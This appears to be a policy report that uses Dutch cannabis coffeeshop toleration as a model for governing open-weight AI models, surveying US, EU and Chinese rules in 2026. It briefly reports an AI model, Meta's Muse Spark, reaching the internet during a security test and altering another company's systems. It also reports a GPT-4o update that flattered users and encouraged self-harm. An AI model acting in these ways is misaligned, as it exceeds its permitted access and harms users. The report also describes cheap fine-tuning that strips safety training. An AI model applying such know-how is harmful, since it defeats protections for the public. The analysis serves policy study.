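# Tolerated Gray Markets as a Model for Governing AI Capabilities That Cannot Be Banned

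## What a tolerated gray market is, and why published model weights are hard to ban

A tolerated gray market is trade that is formally unlawful or unlicensed but that the authorities knowingly leave alone within limits. The best-known example is the Dutch coffeeshop. The Government of the Netherlands counts about 570 of these cannabis cafés in 102 municipalities, and owners who follow the official conditions can sell weed and hash to adults without fear of prosecution. Growing the cannabis and delivering it to the shops are still crimes. In ten municipalities, an experiment that entered its main phase in April 2025 requires shops to buy from designated growers, but elsewhere owners have to buy from illegal suppliers.

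MacCoun and Reuter (2001), in *Evaluating alternative cannabis regimes*, trace Dutch tolerance of cannabis sales to 1976. International treaties obliged the Netherlands to keep cannabis illegal, so the government kept the law but adopted a written policy of not enforcing it against possession and small sales. Over the next decade, five rules for coffee shops emerged: no advertising, no hard drugs on the premises, no sales to minors, no sales above the quantity limit and no public disturbance. The rule about hard drugs reflects the aim of the whole policy, which is to keep buyers of a less dangerous good away from sellers of a more dangerous one. This is called separation of markets, and the Government of the Netherlands' *Why are coffee shops allowed to sell soft drugs in the Netherlands* still gives it as the reason for the policy. The government did not extend this leniency to large suppliers,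 and in 1995 the Dutch seized 332 tonnes of cannabis, more than two fifths of the European Union's total that year.

A government could treat powerful AI models similarly. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and once the model is public, nobody can recall all the copies. Under partial toleration, possessing such a model would be legal or go unpunished, the law would restrict its sale, and authorities would focus enforcement on chosen targets. Whether this could work depends partly on how well similar policies have worked for drugs and other goods, and partly on how much a model resembles those goods.

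### Black, gray and legal markets

*In the Shadow* (Beckert and Wehinger, 2011), a sociological study of illegal markets, defines a market as illegal if the law forbids the product, the trade in it, or how it is made or sold. The state does not protect property rights or set quality standards in such a market, and it may prosecute the people in it. In a legal market, the state enforces contracts and sets standards, and buyers and sellers do not need to hide from it.

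A black market is an illegal market whose participants the authorities prosecute when they can. In a tolerated gray market, the written law may be just as strict, but the authorities have decided to hold back, and in the Dutch case they have published the terms. *Sale of cannabis in coffeeshops*, the Netherlands Enterprise Agency's guide for business owners, explains that selling drugs is illegal but that a shop meeting the requirements can do it anyway. A street dealer whom the police are too busy to arrest may look tolerated too, but he has no such assurance. Toleration, unlike neglect, gives a seller rules to follow and something to lose by breaking them.

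Trade lawyers use "gray market" in another sense. The US customs regulation *Restrictions on importation of gray market articles* (eCFR) applies the term to foreign-made goods that carry a genuine trademark and enter the country without the permission of the trademark's American owner. This sense, which covers what are also called parallel imports, does not depend on whether officials tolerate the trade.

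### From prohibition to a licensed market

The law can set different rules for possessing, selling and producing a good. Drug policy has examples of most combinations.

| Regime | Holder | Seller | Producer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prohibition | Faces punishment | Faces punishment | Faces punishment |
| Depenalisation | Breaks the law, but normally goes unpunished for small amounts | Faces punishment | Faces punishment |
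| Tolerated retail | Breaks the law, but normally goes unpunished for small amounts | Breaks the law, but avoids prosecution by keeping to conditions | Faces punishment |
| Legal possession without legal sale | Acts lawfully within limits | Faces punishment | Faces punishment for commercial supply |
| Licensed market | Acts lawfully within limits | Acts lawfully with a licence | Acts lawfully with a licence |

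Norway had full prohibition of cannabis throughout the decades that MacCoun and Reuter examined, strictly forbidding both possession and sale. Under depenalisation, possession remains formally prohibited but is no longer punished in practice. Dutch policy on hard drugs comes close to this. According to Bruijn's *Are drugs legal in the Netherlands*, prosecutors do not actively pursue possession of half a gram of a hard drug, or one pill, although selling any amount is a serious crime.

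Dutch cannabis falls under tolerated retail, but possessing it still carries legal risk. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Am I committing a criminal offence*, police who find up to five grams or five plants will confiscate them and generally take no further action. People who have more than that face prosecution.

A good can be legal to possess but not legal to sell. *High stakes*, a study of cannabis prices, lists Minnesota, Virginia and Washington D.C. as places where, in August 2025, adults could lawfully consume cannabis but had no lawful shop to buy it from. Beckert and Wehinger give the older example of human organs, which are legal to have but which American law forbids anyone to buy for transplantation. By contrast, Canada has had a licensed cannabis market since October 2018. An adult there may carry 30 grams, a household may grow four plants, and each province sets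 the rules for distribution and retail, as *Drivers of purchase decisions for cannabis products among consumers* describes.

These regimes cannot be ranked on a single scale from strict to lenient, because Virginia treated people who possessed the drug more leniently than the Netherlands does, but treated shopkeepers more harshly. MacCoun and Reuter also distinguish freedom to possess a drug from commercialisation, meaning open sale with promotion. They think the two have different effects on how many people use the drug, and they suggest depenalising possession and home growing without allowing shops.

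### Weights, downloads and hosted access

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a multinational scientific review. The finished model is stored as a set of computer files.

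The developer can keep those files on its own servers and let customers use the model through an app or a programming interface, which lets other software send requests to the model. A model offered this way is called a hosted model. Customers send questions and receive answers, but the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can read the traffic, cut off a customer, and change or withdraw the model for everyone at once.

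The developer can instead publish the files, usually on a model-sharing platform such as Hugging Face. Whoever downloads them can run the model on their own computer or a rented one without sending requests to the developer. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. People fine-tune models for minority languages, legal drafting or medical note-taking, and doing so costs very little compared with the original training. Some companies also sell fine-tuning of hosted models, but the provider keeps the weights.

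Open-weight models are often called "open source", though most developers withhold the training data and code that the term implies. Some also restrict how their models may be used, as Meta does in its Llama licence. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) doubt that developers can do much to enforce such terms. They cite allegations that Llama models had been used for Chinese military purposes that the licence prohibited.

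In the terms of the table above, the developer is the producer and anyone with a copy of the files is a holder. The files are normally free, so the nearest equivalents to sellers are the platforms that distribute weights and the companies that charge for running them. Either could serve as a chokepoint, a party that many users must go through and that the law can reach. Weights also present a complication that cannabis does not, because every holder can become a distributor by uploading a file and still keep the original.

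### Why a published model resists a ban

In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft's Asian laboratory released an open-weight language model, WizardLM 2, and then realised that they had skipped a required test for toxic output. Microsoft deleted the model from the hosting sites within hours. According to Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024), several people had already downloaded it, and they uploaded copies to Hugging Face and to GitHub, a site for sharing software.

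The WizardLM 2 episode is good evidence that a publisher cannot recall a model. It is weaker evidence about what a state could do, because nobody threatened to penalize the people who re-uploaded the model, and nobody had shown it to be dangerous. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing a model from the main platforms significantly hinders many casual malicious users, though a motivated person can still find a stored or rehosted copy.

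A company has much more control over a model it hosts than over one whose weights it has published. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the earlier version because outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI gave up that option for gpt-oss-120b when it published the model's weights. Casper and colleagues put downloads of that model at more than 3 million a month from Hugging Face alone. A developer can publish a repaired version of such a model but cannot make anyone install it.

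The developer also cannot see what people do with the copies. Hosted providers can check who their customers are, look for patterns of misuse and close accounts, but no one can do this centrally for open weights. Researchers are working on partial substitutes, such as hiding distinctive patterns in the weights and identifying which model a modified one descends from. Making these methods withstand deliberate modification is an unsolved problem. Tracing is also difficult because a model may be altered and redistributed several times in different countries before it causes harm, and by then it may be unclear who should be held responsible.

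A hosted model's safeguards include external filters that screen requests and answers, and training that teaches the model to refuse certain requests. Someone running the model privately can leave out the filters and undo the refusals with further training. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards are in circulation, and that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. They think enough fine-tuning will defeat any model's safeguards, so protective techniques can at best make removing them laborious. Özcan and colleagues also cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for another purpose.

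Leaving dangerous material out of the training data holds up better, because there is less for an attacker to recover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites work in which this prevented harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. Casper and colleagues describe the results as mixed, with good outcomes for some biological knowledge and one negative finding on gpt-oss. They are unsure whether filtering can deal with dual-use capabilities, which serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Finding flaws in software, for example, is as useful for repairing a program as for breaking into it, and a developer can hardly remove one ability without the other. Filtering also happens before release, so a government cannot apply it to a model that is already public.

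### Three meanings of "cannot be banned"

People who call open-weight models impossible to ban may be making any of three claims, and different evidence bears on each.

One reason a ban may be impossible is that higher law forbids it. A constitution may protect the activity, or a treaty may prevent the legislature from banning it. MacCoun and Reuter make a related point when they predict that legal cannabis would be promoted especially heavily in the United States because of that country's attachment to commercial free speech. An American state that allowed the sale might struggle to prohibit the advertising. For model weights, the corresponding argument would be that publishing them is protected expression, which would hold, at most, in countries whose courts accepted it. Higher law can also prevent legalisation, as treaties did in the Netherlands, leaving toleration as the available course.

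Another claim is that a ban would be lawful but unenforceable. The previous section supports this for models already in circulation, but much less of it applies before release. At that stage there is a single identifiable developer with a very large training bill, and a government with authority over that developer can forbid publication. After release, the ban has to reach every holder. It also has to work across borders, since a prohibition in one country does not bind a developer in another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of priorities for AI safety research, treats the misuse of open weights as a shared international interest for this reason, and recommends tools for tracing harmful models because prevention alone will not suffice. Enforceability is a matter of degree, though. A law that leaves thousands of copies in private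 hands may still keep a model off the sites where most people would look for it.

The remaining claim is that a government could enforce the ban to some useful extent but would do more harm than good. MacCoun and Reuter judged this to be true of cannabis. They accepted that the drug causes accidents, dependence and possibly cancer, but thought that criminalisation did more damage through costly and intrusive policing, unequal treatment, disproportionate sentences and a large black market. Beckert and Wehinger argue that harm in a market does not by itself justify prohibiting it, because a government must also consider the illegal market likely to replace it and what regulation could have achieved. The losses from banning open weights would include independent safety research, cheap access for people who could never train a model themselves, and the option to keep sensitive data on one's own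 machine. A government would have to weigh these losses against what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Marginal risk is hard to estimate, and a series of small increases can add up to a large one.

Dutch authorities know where the coffeeshops are and could close them, but tolerate them because they judge that enforcing a ban would do more harm than good. The case for tolerating published model weights is more often that a ban cannot be enforced. That argument covers only models that are already out, whereas the argument that a ban would do more harm than good, if it succeeds, also covers models that nobody has released yet.

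### Where the positions divide

Some people would tolerate possession of open-weight models but restrict their sale, others would ban the dangerous ones, and others would keep them all fully legal and prepare society for the consequences. Much of their disagreement is about four questions.

The most basic question is whether toleration reduces harm, compared both with a ban and with open legality. The second is whether restrictions cause leakage, the movement of supply or demand from a restricted channel to a less regulated one. If a platform removes a model and its users download it from a site with no rules, the restriction may have achieved little or made matters worse. The third is whether selective enforcement stays consistent. A policy that depends on prosecutors' discretion is open to enforcement drift, a change over time in what the authorities enforce without a matching decision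 about the written rule. The last is whether lessons from physical goods apply to files. Cannabis is used up when someone smokes it, so the shop needs new deliveries that the police can try to intercept, whereas a downloaded model works for as long as someone keeps the file.

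## How governments treat open-weight models in late 2026

The United States, the European Union and China all let private individuals download, run and modify general-purpose open-weight models. Some countries have narrow offences, such as possessing a tool for generating child abuse images. The rules in the US, EU and China differ more on who may publish a model, who may offer a service built on it, and who may not use it.

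| Activity | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possession | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Publishing weights | Lawful, with no required review | Lawful, with heavier duties for developers of the most capable models | Lawful, though the government has drafted export controls on AI technology |
| Commercial service | Lawful for private customers | Lawful, with duties that depend on the purpose | Usually needs registration if open to the public |
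| Use | Federal civilian agencies must remove DeepSeek products | Illegal for a few purposes, such as social scoring | Lighter rules inside an organisation than for public services |

### The American dispute over Chinese models

The first models American officials tried to restrict in 2026 were hosted ones. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026) calls the controls unprecedented. The government lifted them nearly three weeks later, after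 Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the reversal showed how hard it is to sustain such a restriction while comparable capabilities are available elsewhere.

The directive took effect quickly because Anthropic ran the models on its own servers. On 16 July the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, it scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a much lower price than its rivals. Washington had no authority over Moonshot, which could not have recalled downloaded copies anyway.

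Parts of the Trump administration had already wanted to restrict Chinese open models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes several plans from 2025. Officials considered putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and issuing a security advisory to discourage companies from using their models. The Commerce Department circulated draft rules based on its powers over supply chains. The White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who feared stifling innovation blocked all of these plans. The executive order would have come close to partial toleration, since it restricted commercial service but not private possession.

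The Entity List plan came back in 2026. In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that an interagency panel had approved listing DeepSeek, another Chinese developer of open models, and more than 100 other Chinese companies. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

After Kimi K3 appeared, public debate turned to theft. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, which American companies commonly do to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, defended this practice but accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would examine prominent Chinese models for stolen intellectual property and could sanction their makers, according to SiliconANGLE's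 *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). Both men said they supported open models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggests that distinguishing theft from the release of open models could let the government act against Chinese companies without broadly restricting open weights.

The security case against Kimi K3 was weaker than the commercial alarm implied. In the same week, the US and UK government institutes that test AI models jointly found that its cyber capabilities were significantly below those of other leading models. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's.

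Officials then spent weeks debating sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for restrictions on national security grounds, while Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta lobbied against them, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises *New York Times* reporting. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, thought the fight was mostly about money and market power. The administration backed off for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive. Even before that, the White House had preferred banning particular models to a blanket ban, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

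### A voluntary review without open weights

Meanwhile, the government was preparing a system for checking new models before release. In a June executive order, it asked developers for access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days, down from the 90 days officials had considered earlier. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* notes that the order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence for developing, publishing or distributing a model.

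The administration previewed the resulting framework to AI companies on 4 August but did not plan to publish it. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers only closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It also explicitly states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the review was a form of cooperation before release and was never suited to Chinese laboratories. He said officials were still separately negotiating limits on the use of Chinese models.

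The exclusion may not last. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials at the August meeting told companies they were considering extending the review to open weights.

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) criticises the exclusion using the case of Meta's Muse Spark. During a security test, version 1.1, a hosted model, reached the internet through a misconfiguration and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy saw no reason to exempt the newer model from the testing expected of the older one merely because people could download it. The argument is strong because a government can do most about an open model before its release.

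### Limits on government purchasing

The clearest American restriction applies to the government itself. An order from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) bars federal civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek products and requires them to remove those they have. It also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's technology. DHS issued the order on 24 July but did not publish it until 20 October (Nagle, 2026, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*). Agencies had 60 days to request an exception. Private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, 2026, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*).

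According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), most of DHS's reasons concern DeepSeek's hosted service, which collects users' personal information and has its servers in China, where the authorities have extensive access to private companies' systems. Those reasons hardly apply to an agency running downloaded weights on its own computers. DHS covered that case by adding that the models themselves might contain malware or other vulnerabilities. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and accused Washington of overstretching the concept of national security.

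Congress has been considering wider limits. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a House bill, introduced on 1 October, that would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software that relies on them. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would impose a similar rule on the Department of Defense and names ten companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The rule would also cover "derivative models", which others make by fine-tuning, distilling, compressing or merging a restricted model. It would be hard to enforce against a supplier who hid a model's origin. By mid-October the defence bill had passed the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*), but the Senate's provision was not yet law.

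Purchasing rules can also affect private use. A software company that wants federal customers may find it easier to avoid Chinese models altogether than to maintain two versions of its product. Zhou expects this chilling effect among defence contractors and firms in regulated industries.

The administration has also acted against Chinese companies without restricting published weights. In September three federal agencies publicly accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from American models. Zhou found that no Entity List designation over distillation had followed by mid-October. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies linked to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. That case concerned trade secrets taken from Google, according to the Associated Press report *Beijing blasts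 US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms* (2026).

A November Commerce Department rule blocks Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). It also restricts chip sales to outside data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The rule could slow the training of future models, but it does not affect copies of existing ones.

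Four days later, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report that found Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. In the foreword, the chairmen compared the models to Huawei and ZTE equipment, which American carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012 and which later cost billions of dollars to remove. The report recommended building an American alternative, finding out which models organisations are running, sharing threat information, penalising illicit extraction and working with allies.

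### What an American ban could reach

An administration that wanted to ban Chinese weights could use its existing powers more easily against companies than against files. Under the Entity List rules, nobody may send a listed organisation goods, software or technology covered by American export law without a licence. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to get American chips, but would not by itself forbid an American to download Kimi K3, because the file comes from Moonshot rather than going to it. Axios describes a listing as effectively cutting off American access, and companies' reactions might have that effect even though the rule itself doesn't forbid access. A cloud company that worked with Moonshot might send it technical data or engineering help, and many would probably drop its models to avoid the risk of breaking the rule.

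Export law also excludes most software and technology that anyone can obtain and freely pass on. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to control the export of the most powerful models' weights. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the rule applied above a threshold of training computation but still exempted models whose weights were public. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the rule for leaving most open-source AI development outside the controls. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.

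The Commerce Department could narrow the exclusion in its own regulations. It has already done so for some gun-making computer files, which remain under export control even after someone posts them online. A similar exception for weights would bind American developers before they published a model, but it would do little about a file that a Chinese company had published from China.

Sanctions raise a different difficulty. Most rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president block dealings with foreign parties during a declared emergency. Congress later amended it so that the president cannot use it to regulate, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials". This exemption applies to any format, and the statute's examples include publications, films and CD-ROMs. In 2020 two federal courts relied on the exemption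 when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok.

Courts have not settled whether weights count as informational materials. Weights are files of numbers that people can copy and study, but most people want them so they can run the model. Sanctions on Moonshot could probably stop Americans from investing in the company or paying for its hosted service, even if downloading the weights stayed legal. The supply-chain powers that Commerce considered using in 2025 rest on the same statute as the sanctions. In 2024 the department used those powers to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software, but told existing customers they would face no penalty for continuing to use it. An administration could try to apply this kind of partial toleration to companies that sell access to Chinese models.

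The First Amendment's limits on regulating model weights are also unsettled. American appeals courts have held that source code, the text programmers write, can be protected speech, but have allowed some restrictions aimed at what the code does. Weights are a harder case because nobody writes them by hand and hardly anyone can read them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. Congress could get around the limits on emergency powers by passing a new statute, as it did for TikTok in 2024, but a statute could not override the First Amendment. Rules for the government's own purchases avoid most of these problems, which may partly explain why Washington has moved furthest on procurement.

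### The European Union

The European Union has written rules for open models. Its AI Act of 2024 places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, the company that develops it and puts it on the European market. Every provider must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers must normally also prepare technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model. The Act exempts open-source providers from the documentation duties and, if they are outside Europe, from having to appoint a representative there.

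To qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions, a model must have published weights and a licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute it. Guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025 rule out charging for the model. They also exclude licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, or that impose special terms on companies with many users. Meta's Llama licence appears to fail this test because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to seek separate permission.

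The exemption also does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model against attack, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not it publishes the weights. An open-weight developer can do much of this work before release, but it may never learn of an incident on someone else's computer.

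The Commission's guidelines suggest that someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original (about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model trained with 10²⁵). Removing a model's safeguards takes relatively little computation, so someone who did this and republished the result would normally take on none of a model provider's duties. Other laws could still apply, as could the Act's own rules if that person built the model into a regulated product. The Act's duties for users do not apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

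The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order could shut off access to a hosted model across Europe. It could also remove published weights from the provider's site and the main platforms, but copies in private hands would remain. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

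### China

China regulates public-facing AI services much more closely than private use. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China but exclude companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A company can therefore download an open-weight model and use it internally without registering it under these measures, though general laws on data and content still apply.

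A company that turns the same model into a public chatbot must also prevent forbidden content. If the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the company must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. A technical standard issued in 2024 also directed companies building on someone else's model to choose one that had already been registered. This makes the public service the main point of control. The authorities do not have to find every copy of a model if they can control the apps most people would use to access it.

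More recently, in October 2026, China drafted export controls on AI technology that exempt open source. Kimi K3's weights were already public by then and should be exempt, but it is less certain that future models would be. If a first release counts as exporting a restricted technology, a Chinese developer might need a licence before publishing a model, which would give the government control before release, when a ban is most practical.

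So far the Chinese state has had reasons to encourage developers to publish model weights. The House Homeland Security Committee describes open-weight distribution as a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and says state policy and capital support it. That is an adversary's account of Chinese motives, but it fits a draft that exempts published models while tightening control over other exports.

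### Toleration, gaps and indecision

Of the three, China's arrangement is closest to partial toleration. It looks deliberate, since the government wrote the exclusion for private and internal use into its measures and concentrates enforcement on public services. The European exemption is equally deliberate but closer to conditional legality, because a provider that meets the terms acts lawfully and does not depend on a prosecutor's restraint. America's exclusion for published software is also deliberate, since two administrations could have ended it for model weights and did not.

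Europe's computation threshold for people who modify models leaves a gap. It spares small developers from duties meant for large ones, which is sensible for someone adapting a model to a minority language, but it also spares people who remove safeguards, because the amount of computation is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. The American review has a different gap because it deliberately leaves out open models. That choice was being reconsidered within a day of the review's preview, and the terms have not been published.

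American policy on Chinese models is mostly indecision. Officials approved a blacklisting and then postponed it for diplomatic reasons, and they threatened sanctions before backing off under pressure from industry. The result resembles a gray market in that the government accuses Moonshot of building Kimi K3 on stolen technology, yet knowingly leaves American companies free to use the model and sell access to it. Unlike a Dutch coffeeshop owner, who has published rules to follow, an American cloud company cannot tell what would protect its business if the administration changed its mind.

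## The case for tolerating possession and restricting sale

Supporters of partial toleration argue that punishing possession is expensive and reaches few of the people who possess a good, while a small number of sellers account for most of its spread and are much easier to police. Scholars of drug policy and copyright developed most of this argument long before anyone applied it to AI.

### Sources in drug policy and copyright

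MacCoun and Reuter concluded that letting people possess cannabis and grow their own would bring many of the benefits of full legalisation with few of the dangers. In the places they studied, removing penalties for possession had not noticeably raised use. They were more worried that legal suppliers would weaken any rules against promotion, citing legalised gambling and cigarettes as precedents.

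They also admitted that merely ending penalties for possession is flawed. It is hard to explain why selling the drug is a crime if having it is acceptable, and buyers still depend on a black market. They suggested that Alaska's approach might be a good compromise. The state let people grow cannabis for themselves and give it away, so users did not need a dealer.

In *Neither Prohibition nor Legalization*, the drug-policy scholar Mark Kleiman (1992) called his own middle course "grudging toleration". A *New York Times* passage reproduced in the Marron Institute's *The Real Problem With Legal Weed* describes this as legal permission with stiff restrictions and a shared sense that the behaviour is barely acceptable. Kleiman made a more specific proposal in *Against Excess*, published the same year. According to Reason's critical review, *Bringing Up the Middle*, he proposed selling marijuana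 only to people with a user's licence, with shops checking a national database to make sure buyers had not used up their monthly quota. He wanted the same system for alcohol.

This goes further than tolerating possession, because the shops would be legal, and it is more intrusive, because the state would track every purchase. Kleiman's later position was closer to MacCoun and Reuter's. *A Way Forward With Drugs, Ctd* (Appel, 2010) quotes him arguing against commercial cannabis and for a "grow your own" policy. Kleiman put the lifetime risk of problem use at about 10 per cent for cannabis users and at least 15 per cent for drinkers, but noted that the cannabis figure came from a period when the drug was illegal and expensive. He thought toleration would fail for cocaine, so anyone who applies his argument to AI has to decide which capabilities are more like cannabis and which are more like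 cocaine.

The copyright version of the argument is closer to AI in one respect, because it concerns goods that people can copy. In *Tolerated Use* (2008), the legal scholar Tim Wu uses the title phrase for copying that technically infringes copyright but that rights holders leave alone. His earlier Slate article, also titled *Tolerated Use* (2007), gives the example of Harry Potter fan sites. In 2001 lawyers for Warner Bros. sent threatening letters to teenagers who ran such sites. The company later left most of the sites alone and even invited the editor of one to film premieres, but it still went after large sites that sold unauthorised merchandise.

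Wu recounts that Lawrence Lessig, another legal scholar, asked him why anyone should put up with tolerated use. Lessig argued that if fan art is harmless, the law should permit it. Wu thought he had a point, but did not expect Congress to act, because media companies are well organised and fans are not. On this view, toleration is a stopgap for a legislature that cannot fix the law. In the 2008 paper, Wu proposed a "copyright no action policy", in which a rights holder publicly commits not to act against certain uses. This resembles the published Dutch guidelines, and it would reduce some of the uncertainty that Lessig disliked.

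Copyright differs from AI in who bears the harm. Warner Bros. could weigh its own losses against the free publicity, whereas a government that tolerates a dangerous model accepts risks on behalf of people who may never use it.

### The argument step by step

One argument for tolerating possession is that a ban would be hard to enforce. The police would usually have to search someone's computer to find a model on it. Each search would find one holder out of possibly millions, and that person might have done nothing harmful. A ban limited to models without safeguards would not be much easier to enforce. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A person with an ordinary, lawful model could therefore make a forbidden one in an evening and delete it the next day. A ban on possession would still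 deter some people, but probably those least likely to misuse the model.

The case also assumes that promotion and convenience turn a niche good into a popular one. MacCoun and Reuter cite maps of Amsterdam that show coffeeshops at nine locations in 1980 and 102 in 1988. The first shops were mostly in unattractive buildings on back streets, while later ones were in prominent places and promoted the drug more openly. Cannabis use among young Dutch people rose sharply in the same period, and MacCoun and Reuter attribute part of the rise to this commercialisation.

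With AI, the difference in convenience can be larger. Running a modified model yourself means finding the right files, having a powerful enough computer and setting up the software. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) reports that a user of a typical "nudify" site, which makes fake nude pictures of real people, needs only an email address and an ordinary portrait, and gets the first few images free. Restricting such services should reduce any harm that grows with the number of users. It would do little about harm that one skilled person could cause alone, which is why some people would ban the most dangerous weights.

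Sellers are also easier to find and influence than holders. They have to attract customers, take payments and usually rent servers, and a tolerated seller has a business to lose. In *Going Dutch*, Reinarman (2016) argues that toleration can give the state more control than prohibition. He notes that coffeeshop operators check customers' ages because their licences and incomes depend on it, while street dealers generally do not. He adds that many American high-school students found illegal cannabis easier to get than regulated tobacco or alcohol. That comparison is only suggestive, because the products differ in more than their legal status. The incentive he describes is still plausible for any business that wants to stay open.

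A government with limited resources should therefore concentrate on sellers and leave holders alone unless they commit some other offence. Peter Menell recommended a similar division for copyright in a submission to the US Patent and Trademark Office. Under his proposal, people who share files without profit would face recalibrated damages and a small-claims process, while large commercial infringers would face public enforcement, aided by bounties for whistleblowers.

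### Coffeeshop rules for AI

The Dutch conditions for coffeeshops show what pressure on sellers might involve. The AI counterparts in the table below are analogies made for this report, not part of a published proposal. They apply to "stripped" models, which are open-weight models modified to remove their safeguards. Anyone could possess a stripped model or make one for private use. A business that ran one for the public would technically break the law, but the authorities would tolerate it if it met the conditions. Other open-weight models would stay legal.

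| Condition | In a coffeeshop | For a service running a stripped model |
|---|---|---|
| No advertising | Only a brief sign on the premises | A plain catalogue entry, with no adverts and no boasts about missing safeguards |
| No hard drugs | Neither sale nor presence on the premises | No tools built for serious crime, such as generators of child abuse images |
| No minors | No entry or sale to anyone under 18 | An age check before access |
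| Quantity cap | 5 grams per customer per day, and 500 grams in stock | A limit on each customer's use and on the total number of customers |
| No nuisance | No noise, litter or loitering customers nearby | A duty to investigate complaints and close abusive accounts |

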